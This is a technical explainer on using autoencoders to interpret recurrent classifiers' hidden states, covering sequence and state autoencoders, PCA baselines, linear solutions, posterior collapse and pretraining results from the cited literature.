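# Using autoencoder bottlenecks to interpret the hidden states of recurrent classifiers

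## Recurrent classifiers, hidden states and autoencoders

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a review or the readings of a sensor, one element at a time. After each element, it updates a vector called the hidden state and carries it forward to the next step. A recurrent classifier uses the final hidden state to assign the whole sequence to a class, such as "positive review" or "negative review". Early elements can affect the classification only through the hidden state, so explaining what the state holds is a large part of explaining how the classifier works.

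Inspection alone seldom yields such an account, because the state may contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which mean much by themselves. One response is to train an autoencoder, a second network that passes data through a restricted layer and then reconstructs it. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the restricted layer contains a shorter description of the same data, which a person may be able to study.

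### The update and the readout

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, write the update of any recurrent network as a single function F. With the time index shifted by one, their rule is

h_t = F(h_(t-1), x_t)

Here x_t is the vector for the element at step t (for text, a list of numbers representing a word), h_(t-1) is the state from the previous step, and h_t is the new state. F has the same weights at every step. In the simplest networks, it multiplies the old state by one weight matrix and the input by another, adds the results, and applies tanh to each number, which maps it to a value between -1 and 1.

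The readout is the final layer, which turns the last state h_T into class scores. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the usual form, p = softmax(U h_T). Each row of U holds the weights for one class, so U h_T contains one score per class. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum to give probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the component of h_T along one direction, given by the difference between the two rows of U. Components of earlier states along other directions can still matter, because F may convert them into movement along the readout direction at a later step.

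A network's trajectory on a sequence is the series of states h_1, h_2, ..., h_T that it passes through. Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021), in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*, recorded a trained classifier's trajectories on all its test sequences and applied the readout to every intermediate state, as if the sequence had ended there. For one film review, the prediction started positive and turned negative as the network processed more of the text. They also note that the same word can produce very different states depending on the words before it, so individual inputs can't simply be mapped to states.

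Many recurrent classifiers use a gated version of F. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step and multiplies entry by entry into another vector. A value near 0 blocks an entry, and a value near 1 lets it through. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) keeps one state vector. Its update gate sets how far each entry moves from its old value towards a newly proposed one, and its reset gate sets how much of the old state enters the proposal. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) describes the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps two vectors, a cell vector c_t that serves as the memory and an output vector h_t. A forget gate scales down the old cell contents, an input gate controls how much new material the network adds to them, and an output gate controls how much of the cell appears in h_t.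 Because the network adds new material to the cell instead of overwriting it, an entry can persist over many steps.

The full hidden state of an LSTM is the pair of h_t and c_t, though papers often use the name for h_t alone. An analyst who records only h_t can miss a cell entry that is hidden by a closed output gate but affects the answer twenty steps later. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, found the cell vectors easier to work with than the output vectors. When a network stacks several recurrent layers, each layer has its own state, and the next step depends on all of them.

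### Why single units rarely suffice

The obvious way to read a state is to plot the value of one unit (one entry of the vector) along a text and look for a pattern, and sometimes this works. Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They found one cell that in effect counted line length, starting high on each line and decaying until the next newline, and another that switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for some 230 characters. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a more striking case, in a network of 4,096 units trained only to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. A threshold on one of those units classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096.

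These are exceptions, and both come from networks trained to predict text, not to classify it. Ming and colleagues measured how much each word changes each unit by averaging h_t − h_(t-1) over every occurrence of the word (for LSTMs they used the cell vector). In general, a word changed almost every unit, and a single unit could respond strongly to a set of words. In one of their LSTMs, cells 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", with opposite signs. Someone looking at only one of these cells would not learn that the other carried much the same information. More generally, *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) reports that some cells are interpretable, but that it is hard to draw definite, quantitative conclusions from them and that trying to do so becomes less useful as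 networks grow.

Some of this difficulty comes from the choice of coordinates. Suppose a network keeps two quantities, a and b, and stores them in two units as a + b and a − b. Both units respond to both quantities, and neither gives the value of a by itself. But half the sum of the units is a and half their difference is b, so a change of axes makes the state readable. Superposition is a harder case, in which a network represents more features than its state has dimensions, so no change of axes can give each feature its own axis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that units with mixed responses also arise in models with spare capacity, so such units do not show which case applies. The distinction matters when choosing an autoencoder, because a narrow code suits a state that holds a few mixed quantities but will lose most of a state that holds thousands.

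### Encoder, bottleneck, decoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which maps an input v to a code z = E(v), and a decoder D, which maps the code to a reconstruction D(z). Training adjusts both parts to lower the reconstruction error, which for vectors is the average squared distance between v and D(E(v)). For sequences of symbols, the decoder gives a probability to each possible symbol, and the error is the negative log-likelihood of the correct symbols, which is large where the decoder gave the correct symbol a low probability.

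Without a restriction on the code, the encoder and decoder could copy the input and we would learn nothing. The bottleneck, the layer between them, can restrict the code in several ways. A narrow bottleneck has fewer units than the input has dimensions. A sparse bottleneck may have more, but only a few can be nonzero at once. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, compares these two designs. A discrete bottleneck limits each unit to a few fixed values. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) use a discrete bottleneck they call a quantized bottleneck network. Its units take the values -1, 0 and 1, so eight units have at most 3^8 = 6,561 combinations.

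Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest narrow bottleneck and needs no neural network. It subtracts the mean from the data, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The coordinates along the first M directions are the code. No other linear encoder and decoder with an M-number code can reconstruct the same data with a lower average squared error, so PCA is the baseline that a trained narrow autoencoder has to beat to justify its extra layers.

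Principal component analysis can be a hard baseline to beat. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the individual units of an LSTM sentiment classifier hard to interpret at a glance. But when they pooled its states over 1,000 test reviews, the first two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance. The states of an untrained network on the same reviews spread over many more dimensions. In the plane of the top two components, words like "amazing" moved the state towards one end, words like "horrible" moved it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. So the state as a whole can be simple even when its individual units are hard to interpret. The 90% figure still needs some care, because squared error weights a direction by how much the states vary along it, and a classifier may depend on a direction along which they vary very little.

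### Two objects under one name

Phrases such as "an autoencoder for a recurrent network" cover two different analyses, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

A sequence autoencoder learns from the input sequences alone, without a classifier. A recurrent encoder reads the sequence into one fixed-size vector, and a recurrent decoder tries to rebuild the sequence from it. *Optimizing Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks on an FPGA-based Accelerator* (2021) presents a recurrent autoencoder for detecting anomalies alongside a recurrent classifier. Both use LSTM layers and summarise the series in the encoder's last hidden state, but they are separate networks, so the code of one is not direct evidence about the other. A sequence autoencoder can show which regularities in the data permit a short description, and which sequences resemble each other in those terms. Relabelling the data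 and training a new classifier for a different task would leave the autoencoder and its codes unchanged.

To build a state autoencoder, the analyst first trains the classifier, runs it on many sequences and records the hidden states, then fits an encoder and decoder to those vectors. The analyst uses the autoencoder to find how few terms are enough to describe the states this network visits, and which differences between inputs remain in them. The autoencoder must not influence the classifier. *Coloring the Black Box* (2019) allows the two networks to train at the same time, but only with gradients blocked between the hidden activations and the autoencoder. Without that block, the classifier would drift towards states that are easy to compress.

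Pretraining can cause confusion between the autoencoder and the classifier, because the same weights can serve as both in turn. Radford and colleagues describe earlier work by Dai and Le, who first trained a recurrent network as a sequence autoencoder and then fine-tuned it as a classifier. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a code that described the network before may not describe it afterward. In a mixed design, the trained network acts as the encoder and only the decoder is new. *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures* (2018) uses such decoders to find out what information the states of trained language and speech networks contain.

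### What an interpretation looks like: strings without "000"

The Tomita grammars are seven small languages that serve as a standard benchmark. The fourth consists of the strings of zeros and ones that never contain three zeros in a row. A classifier for this language needs to distinguish four cases: the string so far ends in no zeros, one zero or two zeros, or it has already contained three in a row.

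| Situation so far | If the next symbol is 0 | If the next symbol is 1 | Answer if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| No zeros at the end | One zero | No zeros | Accept |
| One zero at the end | Two zeros | No zeros | Accept |
| Two zeros at the end | Failed | No zeros | Accept |
| Failed: "000" has occurred | Failed | Failed | Reject |

A correct classifier must also distinguish at least these four situations. If it treated "one zero" and "two zeros" alike, it would have to give the same answer after a "0" was added to 10 and to 100, but 100 is acceptable and 1000 is not. Similarly, adding "00" separates "no zeros" from "one zero", and adding "0" separates "no zeros" from "two zeros". "Failed" already differs from the rest in its answer. No correct classifier needs a fifth situation, because two strings in the same situation have the same correct answer whatever is added to both.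 This holds regardless of the network's size. Koul and colleagues trained a GRU with ten units on this language and extracted a machine that had exactly four states after they merged equivalent ones.

An interpretation of such a network would be a rule that assigns every recorded state to a row of the table, together with evidence that the network moves between rows as the table specifies. The interpretation predicts the network's answers on untested strings, and one wrong prediction shows that the table does not fully describe the network.

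The example also shows how much the two kinds of autoencoder can differ. There are 2^50 strings of length 50, about a million billion, and a sequence autoencoder that rebuilt them all would need a different code for each. The classifier can discard nearly all of that information without changing its answers. A state autoencoder fitted to the GRU lies somewhere in between. Two strings that both end in a single zero may leave the GRU in slightly different states, and the difference may not affect any later answer. Squared error penalises the loss of a difference whether or not it affects the answers, so the code may contain distinctions that the classifier never uses, and researchers must then separate these from the ones it does use.

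### The order of work

The analyst first chooses whether the autoencoder will reconstruct the input sequence, to answer a question about the data, or the recorded states, to answer a question about the classifier. Using the states also requires choosing which layers to record, whether to include the cell vector of an LSTM, and whether to keep every step or only the last. The analyst then chooses the kind of bottleneck, based on a guess about how the state is organised. A narrow continuous code suits a classifier that adds up evidence, as the sentiment networks seem to do. A discrete code suits one that moves between a few situations, and a sparse code suits a state with many features, only a few of which are present at any one time.

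Fitting the autoencoder is easier than interpreting or testing its code, but the analyst should hold out whole sequences rather than single steps, because neighbouring states in a sequence can be near copies of each other. Interpreting the code means finding which inputs produce each of its values, how it changes from step to step, and how it relates to the class scores. A low reconstruction error shows that the code retains most of the variation in the states, but not that it retains what the classifier uses. A more demanding check, insertion, replaces the state with its reconstruction, lets the classifier continue from there, and counts how often its answer stays the same. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) applies a related check to recent recurrent language models, whose state is a matrix rather than a vector. It replaces single updates to that matrix with learned substitutes and treats successful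 substitution as a stronger criterion than reconstruction.

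## How a sequence autoencoder compresses and rebuilds a sequence

The information a sequence autoencoder keeps in its single code vector depends on the data, the loss, and how much information the decoder gets from elsewhere. A code can seem informative but contain little information, and the reconstruction error can be low for reasons unrelated to the code.

### One training pass

The encoder starts from a state of zeros and reads the items x_1 to x_T in turn. Its last state is the code z, and the decoder receives none of the earlier states. The decoder is a second recurrent network, usually with its own weights. It starts from z and emits one item per step through an output layer. The training algorithm compares each emitted item with the correct one and adds up the errors. It then computes the gradient of the total error (its rate of change with respect to each weight) by working back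 through the decoder, the code and the encoder, and uses it to adjust the weights of both networks slightly.

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used this arrangement to translate English into French. A special symbol marks the end of each sentence, so the output can be longer or shorter than the input. An autoencoder uses the same arrangement with the input itself as the target.

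For symbols, the loss for one sequence is the negative log-likelihood:

L = − Σ_t log p(x_t | z, x_1, ..., x_(t-1))

The earlier items appear in this formula only if the decoder receives them as inputs. If the decoder gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.5 at each of 20 steps, the loss is 20 × 0.693, or about 13.9. Dividing the loss by the number of steps and exponentiating gives the perplexity, which here is 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely symbols at each step.

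For real-valued items the usual loss is the squared distance, again summed over steps:

L = Σ_t ||x_t − x̂_t||²

In *Unsupervised Learning of Video Representations using LSTMs*, Srivastava, Mansimov and Salakhutdinov (2015) used squared error for patches of natural video. For videos of moving handwritten digits, they used cross-entropy, which treats each pixel value as a probability. A decoder trained with squared error tends to output the average of the possibilities when the code doesn't determine which one is right. Their reconstructions of natural patches were very blurry with 2,048 units per layer and much sharper with 4,096.

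The code is often large for something called a bottleneck. The translation network had four layers of 1,000 LSTM cells and represented each sentence with 8,000 numbers (output and cell vectors together), although most sentences had only 20 to 30 words. Compression was heavier in the digit videos, where a layer of 2,048 units had to hold ten frames of 64 by 64 pixels, or 40,960 values. Srivastava and colleagues argue that such a network is unlikely to copy its input because the number of units is fixed however long the sequence is, and because the decoder has to rebuild the sequence from the code using the same weights at every step.

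### What the decoder receives and what it must produce

The most common training method for text is teacher forcing, in which the decoder receives the true previous item at each step, even if its own output was different. This makes training easier because an early mistake does not carry through the rest of the sequence. But to generate a sequence from the code alone, the decoder has to take its own outputs as inputs, and errors can then build up in a way that they never did in training.

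Teacher forcing has a worse drawback for interpretation, because the code can leave out information that the previous item supplies. Srivastava and colleagues point out that most of a video frame is the same as the frame before it. A decoder that receives recent frames therefore gets nearly everything right from them, and only a very small gradient remains to correct errors that depend on the distant past. They also argue in favor of giving the decoder its previous output, because it can then produce one of several possible continuations instead of averaging them. This helps with predicting the future, but the argument has little force for an autoencoder because a reconstruction has only one correct answer.

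A second choice is the order of the target sequence. If the encoder reads T items and the decoder emits them in the same order, every item comes out T steps after it went in. If the decoder emits them in reverse, the last item comes out one step after it went in and the first item 2T − 1 steps after. The average delay is still T, but training can start from some very short delays. Srivastava and colleagues reversed their targets for this reason.

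Sutskever and colleagues did the equivalent in translation by reversing the source sentence, which put the first words of the two languages close together. Test perplexity fell from 5.8 to 4.7, and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100, rose from 25.9 to 30.6. They expected only the early words of the output to benefit, but long sentences improved too, and they say they can't fully explain it. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, warns that the trick assumes a similar word order in the two languages, but this assumption holds exactly in an autoencoder.

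The decoder can also be trained to predict what comes next. Srivastava and colleagues trained one network to rebuild its input, another to predict the frames that followed, and a composite with two decoders that did both from the same code. They reasoned that an autoencoder with enough capacity may memorise its input, which doesn't help prediction, while a pure predictor may keep only the last few frames. To compare the networks, they used each encoder's weights to initialise a classifier of human actions, then trained it on small sets of labelled videos. They did not rank the networks by reconstruction error, because a network can always lower that error by copying.

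| Task used to train the encoder | Accuracy, 10 videos per class (UCF-101) | Accuracy, 4 videos per class (HMDB-51) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random starting weights) | 63.7% | 25.3% |
| Predict the next frames | 64.9% | 27.3% |
| Rebuild the input | 66.2% | 28.6% |
| Both | 67.0% | 29.1% |

The composite model also predicted future frames better than the pure predictor, with a squared error of 210.7 against 225.2 on natural patches, so having to remember the input helped prediction. This is stronger evidence for combining the two tasks than classification accuracy, where the composite and the two single-task models differed so little that I would not rely much on their order.

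### A separate narrow layer

When the code is the encoder's last state, it has one number for each encoder unit. An analyst who wants a code of five numbers would then have to run the encoder on five units, which may be too few to process the sequence. A separate layer removes this constraint by mapping the last state h_T to a short vector z, which another layer expands into the decoder's starting state. The encoder and decoder can then be large while the code stays small.

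In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) put a code layer of this kind between two LSTMs and tried several ways of connecting it. Neither using deeper networks on either side of the code nor giving the decoder the code again at every step made much difference. The deeper versions trained successfully only with highway layers, which pass part of their input through unchanged.

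The narrow layer can also have more than one part. Li and Mandt (2018), in *Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder*, used one code for the whole sequence and a small additional code for each frame. Because the frame codes are small, anything that stays constant tends to go into the shared code. They tested this on eight-frame clips of cartoon characters by keeping the shared code and drawing the frame codes at random. A separately trained classifier's label for the character's hairstyle then differed from the original clip's in 0.06% of cases, and its label for skin colour differed in 3.98%. When they kept the frame codes and randomised the shared one, the label for the action differed in 8.11%. The separation was good but incomplete, and the characters' looks and movements were independent by design, which is seldom guaranteed in real data.

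### Origins

The idea is older than the LSTM versions. Pollack (1990), in *Recursive Distributed Representations*, described the recursive auto-associative memory, whose encoder compresses two or more vectors into one that can itself be used as an input. Applying the encoder repeatedly compresses a list or a tree into a single vector, and the decoder reverses this one step at a time. Srivastava and colleagues similarly compare their encoder to the operation that adds an item to the front of a list in the programming language Lisp, and their decoder to the operations that take the list apart.

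The modern sequence autoencoder takes its form from a 2014 translation network, in which one LSTM reads the input and another writes the translation. In February 2015, Srivastava and colleagues trained the second LSTM to reproduce the input instead, and later that year Dai and Le used this method to pretrain text classifiers. Neuroscientists have since fitted related models to recordings of neurons. Separately, other researchers removed the nonlinearity from the network, which lets them calculate the best weights instead of searching for them.

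### The linear case

A linear sequence autoencoder has the encoder

y_t = A x_t + B y_(t-1), with y_0 = 0

Each item x_t has k numbers and each state y_t has p. Substituting the equation into itself shows what the state contains:

y_t = A x_t + B A x_(t-1) + B² A x_(t-2) + ... + B^(t-1) A x_1

The decoder is a single matrix C. Multiplying the state y_t by C gives the latest item x_t and the previous state y_(t-1). Multiplying y_(t-1) by C then gives x_(t-1), and so on, so the decoder recovers the sequence in reverse order.

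Sperduti (2006), in *Exact Solutions for Recursive Principal Components Analysis of Sequences and Trees*, found weights that do this without error. He began with a memory that does not compress anything, a long vector that holds the newest item first and pads the end with zeros:

r_t = (x_t, x_(t-1), ..., x_1, 0, ..., 0)

When a new item x_t arrives, the matrix R shifts the old contents k places along and the matrix P writes the item into the first k places, giving r_t = P x_t + R r_(t-1). Sperduti then applied principal component analysis to the vectors r_t and dropped every direction in which they did not vary.

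Pasa and Sperduti, in *Pre-training of Recurrent Neural Networks via Linear Autoencoders*, gave a more direct solution. They stacked the vectors r_t for every step of every training sequence as the rows of a data matrix M. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as M = V Λ U^T. The columns of U are directions at right angles to each other, and the diagonal matrix Λ gives the size of the data along each one. Apart from some technicalities such as centring, these directions are the principal components. The solution keeps the p directions with nonzero size and uses y_t = U^T r_t as the state. Carta, Sperduti and Bacciu (2020), in *Encoding-based Memory Modules for Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the weights as

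A = U^T P and B = U^T R U, with C formed by placing A^T above B^T

Multiplying the shift equation by U^T shows why these weights work. The result is y_t = U^T P x_t + U^T R r_(t-1). Since the kept directions contain all the data, r_(t-1) = U y_(t-1) recovers the old memory exactly. Substituting this into the last term turns that term into B y_(t-1), and the whole equation becomes the encoder equation.

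The number of directions with nonzero size is the rank of M. This is also the smallest number of units that permits perfect recall, because a linear decoder can recover every row of M from p numbers only if the rank is at most p. If the first item of the longest sequence is not zero, the rank is at least the number of steps in that sequence, because each row of M reaches one item further back than the row before. The rank is at most k times the number of steps in the longest sequence. Even a sequence that repeats the same number 50 times needs 50 units under this scheme, since the state must also record how many steps have passed.

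Sperduti tested his solution on strings from a small grammar that Pollack had used, with five symbols and up to 30 items per string. The uncompressed memory had 150 numbers, and roughly the first hundred components contained all the variation. With weights computed from 101 strings, the network decoded another 76 strings almost perfectly. He called the result "quite disappointing" from a recursive point of view, because the recurrent network did much the same as principal component analysis on the flattened sequences.

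With fewer units than the rank, the step r_(t-1) = U y_(t-1) is only approximate, and the encoder carries the error into later states. Pasa and Sperduti showed that the formulas then no longer give the best weights. They sketched an iterative procedure for finding better ones but did not use it, because they planned to train the network further anyway. In practice, the number of units can be far below the rank. The longest training piece in one of their music collections had 2,434 steps, and their networks had between 50 and 250 units.

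For linear autoencoders without recurrence, Baldi proved that the principal component analysis solution is the only minimum of the squared error, and that every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point. This minimum determines the overall map from input to reconstruction but not the individual code units, because multiplying the code by any invertible matrix and undoing this in the decoder leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Training a linear autoencoder therefore gives no particular reason to expect a single code unit to be meaningful on its own.

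### Three correlated numbers

A small example shows how much the score depends on the data. Suppose that every sequence consists of three numbers, each with mean zero and variance 1. Neighbouring numbers have a correlation of 0.9, and the first and third have a correlation of 0.81. Considering only complete sequences, and not the partial ones that M also contains, the covariance matrix is

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
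|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| x_2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| x_3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues, which give the variance along each principal component, are about 2.741, 0.190 and 0.069, and they add up to the total variance of 3. The best one-number code therefore keeps 2.741/3, or 91.4%, of the variance, and the best two-number code keeps 97.7%. If the three numbers were independent, all the eigenvalues would be 1, and the same codes would keep 33.3% and 66.7%. Rebuilding the sequence perfectly takes three numbers in both cases, because no eigenvalue is zero.

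The best single number weights the items by 0.571, 0.590 and 0.571, so it is close to a plain sum. A linear encoder with one unit can't produce these weights exactly, because its weights on successive items always have a constant ratio. But with A = B = 1 it computes the running sum, and the best linear reconstruction from that sum keeps about 91.4% of the variance, less than 0.001 percentage points below the best possible with one number.

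So a network whose untrained encoder only adds up its inputs scores over 91% on these data. The sequences (0.8, 1.2, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.2, 0.8) both sum to 3, and the decoder rebuilds both as roughly (0.99, 1.02, 0.99). The code keeps the general level but loses the direction of change. It would be useless to a classifier that had to decide whether the sequence rose or fell from its first item to its last, because the sum has zero correlation with x_3 − x_1.

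Larger networks also fill in what is typical of their training data. Srivastava and colleagues trained a network on videos of two moving digits. Given a video with only one digit, it reproduced that digit fairly well but tended to add a second on top. Given three digits, it merged them into blobs but got the overall motion right. Because a decoded sequence can contain things never in the input, an analyst should compare it with the input before using it to infer what the code holds.

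### A decoder that ignores the code

The same three numbers show how teacher forcing can hide an empty code. A decoder that receives the true previous number can predict 81% of the next number's variance, which is the square of their correlation. Without a code, it explains none of the variance of the first number and 81% for each of the other two, an average of 54%. The average approaches 81% as sequences get longer. A decoder with neither a code nor the previous numbers would explain none of the variance.

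The reconstruction error alone does not reveal this failure. A direct check is to give the decoder the code of a different sequence and measure the loss again. If the loss hardly rises, the decoder was getting its information from the previous items. Comparing the autoencoder with the same kind of network without a code gives similar information.

The failure is most common in variational autoencoders. Their encoder produces a mean and a variance for each code unit, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. Training maximises

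E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) || p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the distribution of codes for the input x, and the prior p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The KL divergence measures how far q is from p and is zero when they are equal. If q equals p for every input, the code contains no information about the input.

Researchers accept this risk because the codes of a plain autoencoder can be hard to interpret as points in a space. Bowman and colleagues encoded two sentences, one about buying groceries and the other about horses, and decoded points on the line between their codes. A plain autoencoder produced strings such as "horses are to buy any groceries". The KL term pushes the codes to fill the space around the prior, so points between codes are more likely to decode into real sentences.

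In most of their training runs, however, the KL term fell to zero, which is now called posterior collapse. The sampled codes are noisy at the start of training, so the decoder can lower its loss more easily by using the previous words. Almost no gradient then reaches the encoder, and the code still carries no information about the input. The 2018 paper *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* describes another symptom, in which different random codes produced nearly the same sentence after training without the remedies below.

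Bowman and colleagues used two remedies. KL annealing gradually raises the weight on the KL term from 0 to 1, so that the encoder can store information before the penalty for doing so takes full effect. Word dropout replaces some of the true previous words, or all of them in the most extreme version, with an unknown-word symbol, which makes the decoder rely more on the code.

On a standard collection of news text, a language model with no code had a test loss of 100 nats per sentence (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The variational autoencoder had a total loss of 101, made up of a reconstruction loss of 99 and a KL term of 2. The average KL term is an upper limit on the information in the code, so the code held at most about three bits about each sentence. When all previous words were hidden from both models, the KL term rose to 15, and the autoencoder's total loss was 125, compared with 135 for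 the language model. The code contributed much more under this restriction, but it still held only a small part of the information in the sentence.

Permanently lowering the weight on the KL term also makes the code carry more information. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) reports that with a weight of 0.001 the network behaved like a plain autoencoder. However, versions that reconstructed sentences better usually generated worse ones from random codes. An analyst who needs faithful reconstruction may therefore want a different weight from one who needs a smooth code space.

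### Loss of early items

The other common failure affects long sequences, and an average over all steps can hide it. With a reversed target, the network has to retain the first item of a 784-item sequence for 1,567 steps before the decoder outputs it. During training, the gradient has to travel back through the same number of steps. If it shrinks by a tenth at each step, about 0.5% is left after 50 steps, so the weights receive almost no signal about how to retain the early items.

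Carta, Sperduti and Bacciu (2020), in *Short-Term Memory Optimization in Recurrent Neural Networks by Autoencoder-based Initialization*, measured vanishing gradients and recall in networks that read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. In an LSTM, the gradient vanished in fewer than 50 steps. To measure recall, they trained a separate linear model for each delay from 1 to 300 steps to reconstruct the pixel read that many steps earlier from the network's current state. A network with a linear memory, initialized with the weights of a linear sequence autoencoder, had the lowest error at both short and long delays. The LSTM did worse, although a linear model can't detect information that the LSTM stores in a nonlinear form.

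The starting weights also strongly affected classification accuracy. A simple recurrent network reached 77.2% when it started from random orthogonal weights and 97.0% when it started from the linear autoencoder's weights. But good recall is not necessary for good classification. An LSTM with the same number of units had reached 97.8% on this task in earlier work that the paper cites.

The problem is visible in a plot of error against item position, where the error rises towards the start of the sequence. Another sign is that the codes group by how their sequences end. Such groups are weak evidence of learned structure, because earlier research that Carta and colleagues cite found that even untrained recurrent networks place inputs with similar endings close together. One remedy, from their work on memory modules, is to divide the memory into parts that update every 1, 2, 4 or more steps,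 so the slower parts cover a long sequence in fewer updates.

Accuracy can drop with sequence length for different reasons, and it can be hard to tell which one applies. Sikka, Jamalabadi and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the temporal dynamics of electroencephalogram (EEG) microstates using recurrent neural networks*, trained LSTM autoencoders on sequences of four recurring patterns of electrical activity on the scalp. The sequences ranged from 50 items (200 milliseconds) to 500 items (2,000 milliseconds). Accuracy was stable up to 400 milliseconds, began to fall at 800, and at 2,000 was no better than for random sequences with similar correlations between neighbouring items. On completely random sequences, it was close to the chance level of 25%. The networks had therefore not learned to copy arbitrary input, and their success on the shorter recordings must have come from regularities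 in the data.

Sikka and colleagues attribute the drop to the brain activity, whose dependence on its own past seems to fade within a second or two. In support, they report that adding units or layers brought no significant improvement, and that accuracy fell in the same way when they recoded the sequences to shorten long runs of one pattern. Neither check rules out a vanishing gradient as the cause. Extra units do not shorten the path the gradient travels, and the recoding replaces at most four items with one symbol, so a 500-item sequence still has at least 125. Training the same network on artificial 500-item sequences with a simple long-range rule would help distinguish the two explanations. If the network failed on those too, the drop would be only weak evidence about the brain.

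## Rebuilding the input from a classifier's hidden state

A sequence autoencoder trained on its own provides information about the data, so an analyst who wants to use reconstruction to understand a classifier has to connect the two networks. Analysts commonly do this in one of three ways. They can start the classifier from a trained encoder's weights, train one encoder on both tasks at once, or train a new decoder to rebuild the input from a finished classifier's hidden states. Only the last method lets them study an existing classifier without changing it.

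### Starting the classifier from a trained encoder

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, trained an LSTM to read a whole document and then reproduce it from the last state. The encoder and decoder shared weights. After about 500,000 training steps, they copied these weights and the word vectors into a classifier and trained the whole classifier further on labelled documents. For comparison, they started other classifiers from random weights or from the weights of a language model, the same network trained only to predict the next word. The table gives the share of test documents that each classifier got wrong.

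| Dataset | Random start | Language model start | Autoencoder start | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 13.50% | 7.64% | 7.24% | 7.42% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (single sentences from reviews) | 20.3% | 21.7% | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups (emails) | 18.0% | 15.3% | 15.6% | 17.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia abstracts, read by character) | 13.64% | 1.50% | 2.34% | 1.74% |

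The language model's error rate on IMDB is 7.64% in the paper's table but 8.98% in its text, so the autoencoder's lead on that dataset is uncertain. On Rotten Tomatoes, the autoencoder helped only when it was also trained on unlabelled reviews from other sources. With 7.9 million Amazon film reviews, the error rate fell to 16.7%.

Much of the gain from pretraining seems to come from easier training. On IMDB, LSTMs with random starting weights broke down when Dai and Le added units or let the gradient travel further back, but pretrained ones did not. On DBpedia, a randomly initialised LSTM reached 1.32% error when trained to predict the label at every step, with later predictions weighted more heavily. The pretrained LSTM reached 1.23% under the same scheme. Dai and Le suggest that pretraining helps because the network can already memorise its input, but they did not measure how much of the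 input their finished classifiers could still reproduce. Pretraining also worked without an autoencoder. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) followed their approach using a language model instead and found it very effective on every dataset.

These error rates show that the encoder's weights were a useful starting point, but not that the classifier still stores what the autoencoder stored. A more recent experiment suggests it may not. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several text encoders and trained a new decoder for each to rebuild 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the encoder's final vector. The decoder got 77.0% of the tokens right for an encoder trained as an autoencoder, 5.5% for one trained as an autoencoder and then for retrieval (matching queries to texts), and 4.7% for one with random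 weights. Badger's networks are not recurrent and retrieval is not classification, but the result shows that further training can remove nearly everything an autoencoder stored in the vector, or at least prevent a similar decoder from recovering it.

### Training one encoder on both tasks

The second design gives the code z to a decoder and a classification layer, and trains all the parts together on a weighted sum of two losses:

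L = L_class(z, y) + λ L_rec(x, x̂)

Here y is the correct label, x̂ is the reconstruction, and λ is the weight on the reconstruction term. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) uses a loss of this kind with LSTMs as encoder and decoder. Unlabelled sequences can also contribute to the reconstruction term. With a related design, *Variational Autoencoders for Semi-supervised Text Classification* (2016) reached an error of 10.3% on IMDB using 2,500 labelled reviews, 7.7 points lower than an LSTM trained on the labelled reviews alone. But the two tasks can interfere with each other. When Dai and Le trained a classifier and an autoencoder jointly on IMDB, the error was 14.70%, about twice that of pretraining followed by fine-tuning and slightly worse than starting from random weights.

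Papers that use joint training often plot the codes and point out that the classes form separate groups, but the loss itself produces these groups. The clearest case is *Semi-supervised classification using a supervised autoencoder for biomedical applications* (2022), where the code has one number per class and a softmax of the code gives the class probabilities. With two classes, training lowers the classification loss by raising z_1 − z_2 for members of the first class and lowering it for members of the second, so two groups on the plot mean that training succeeded. Other versions compute the class scores in a separate output layer, as in *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which takes its design from earlier work by Le and colleagues. The groups may then appear along only some directions of the code, but separating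 the classes still lowers the loss.

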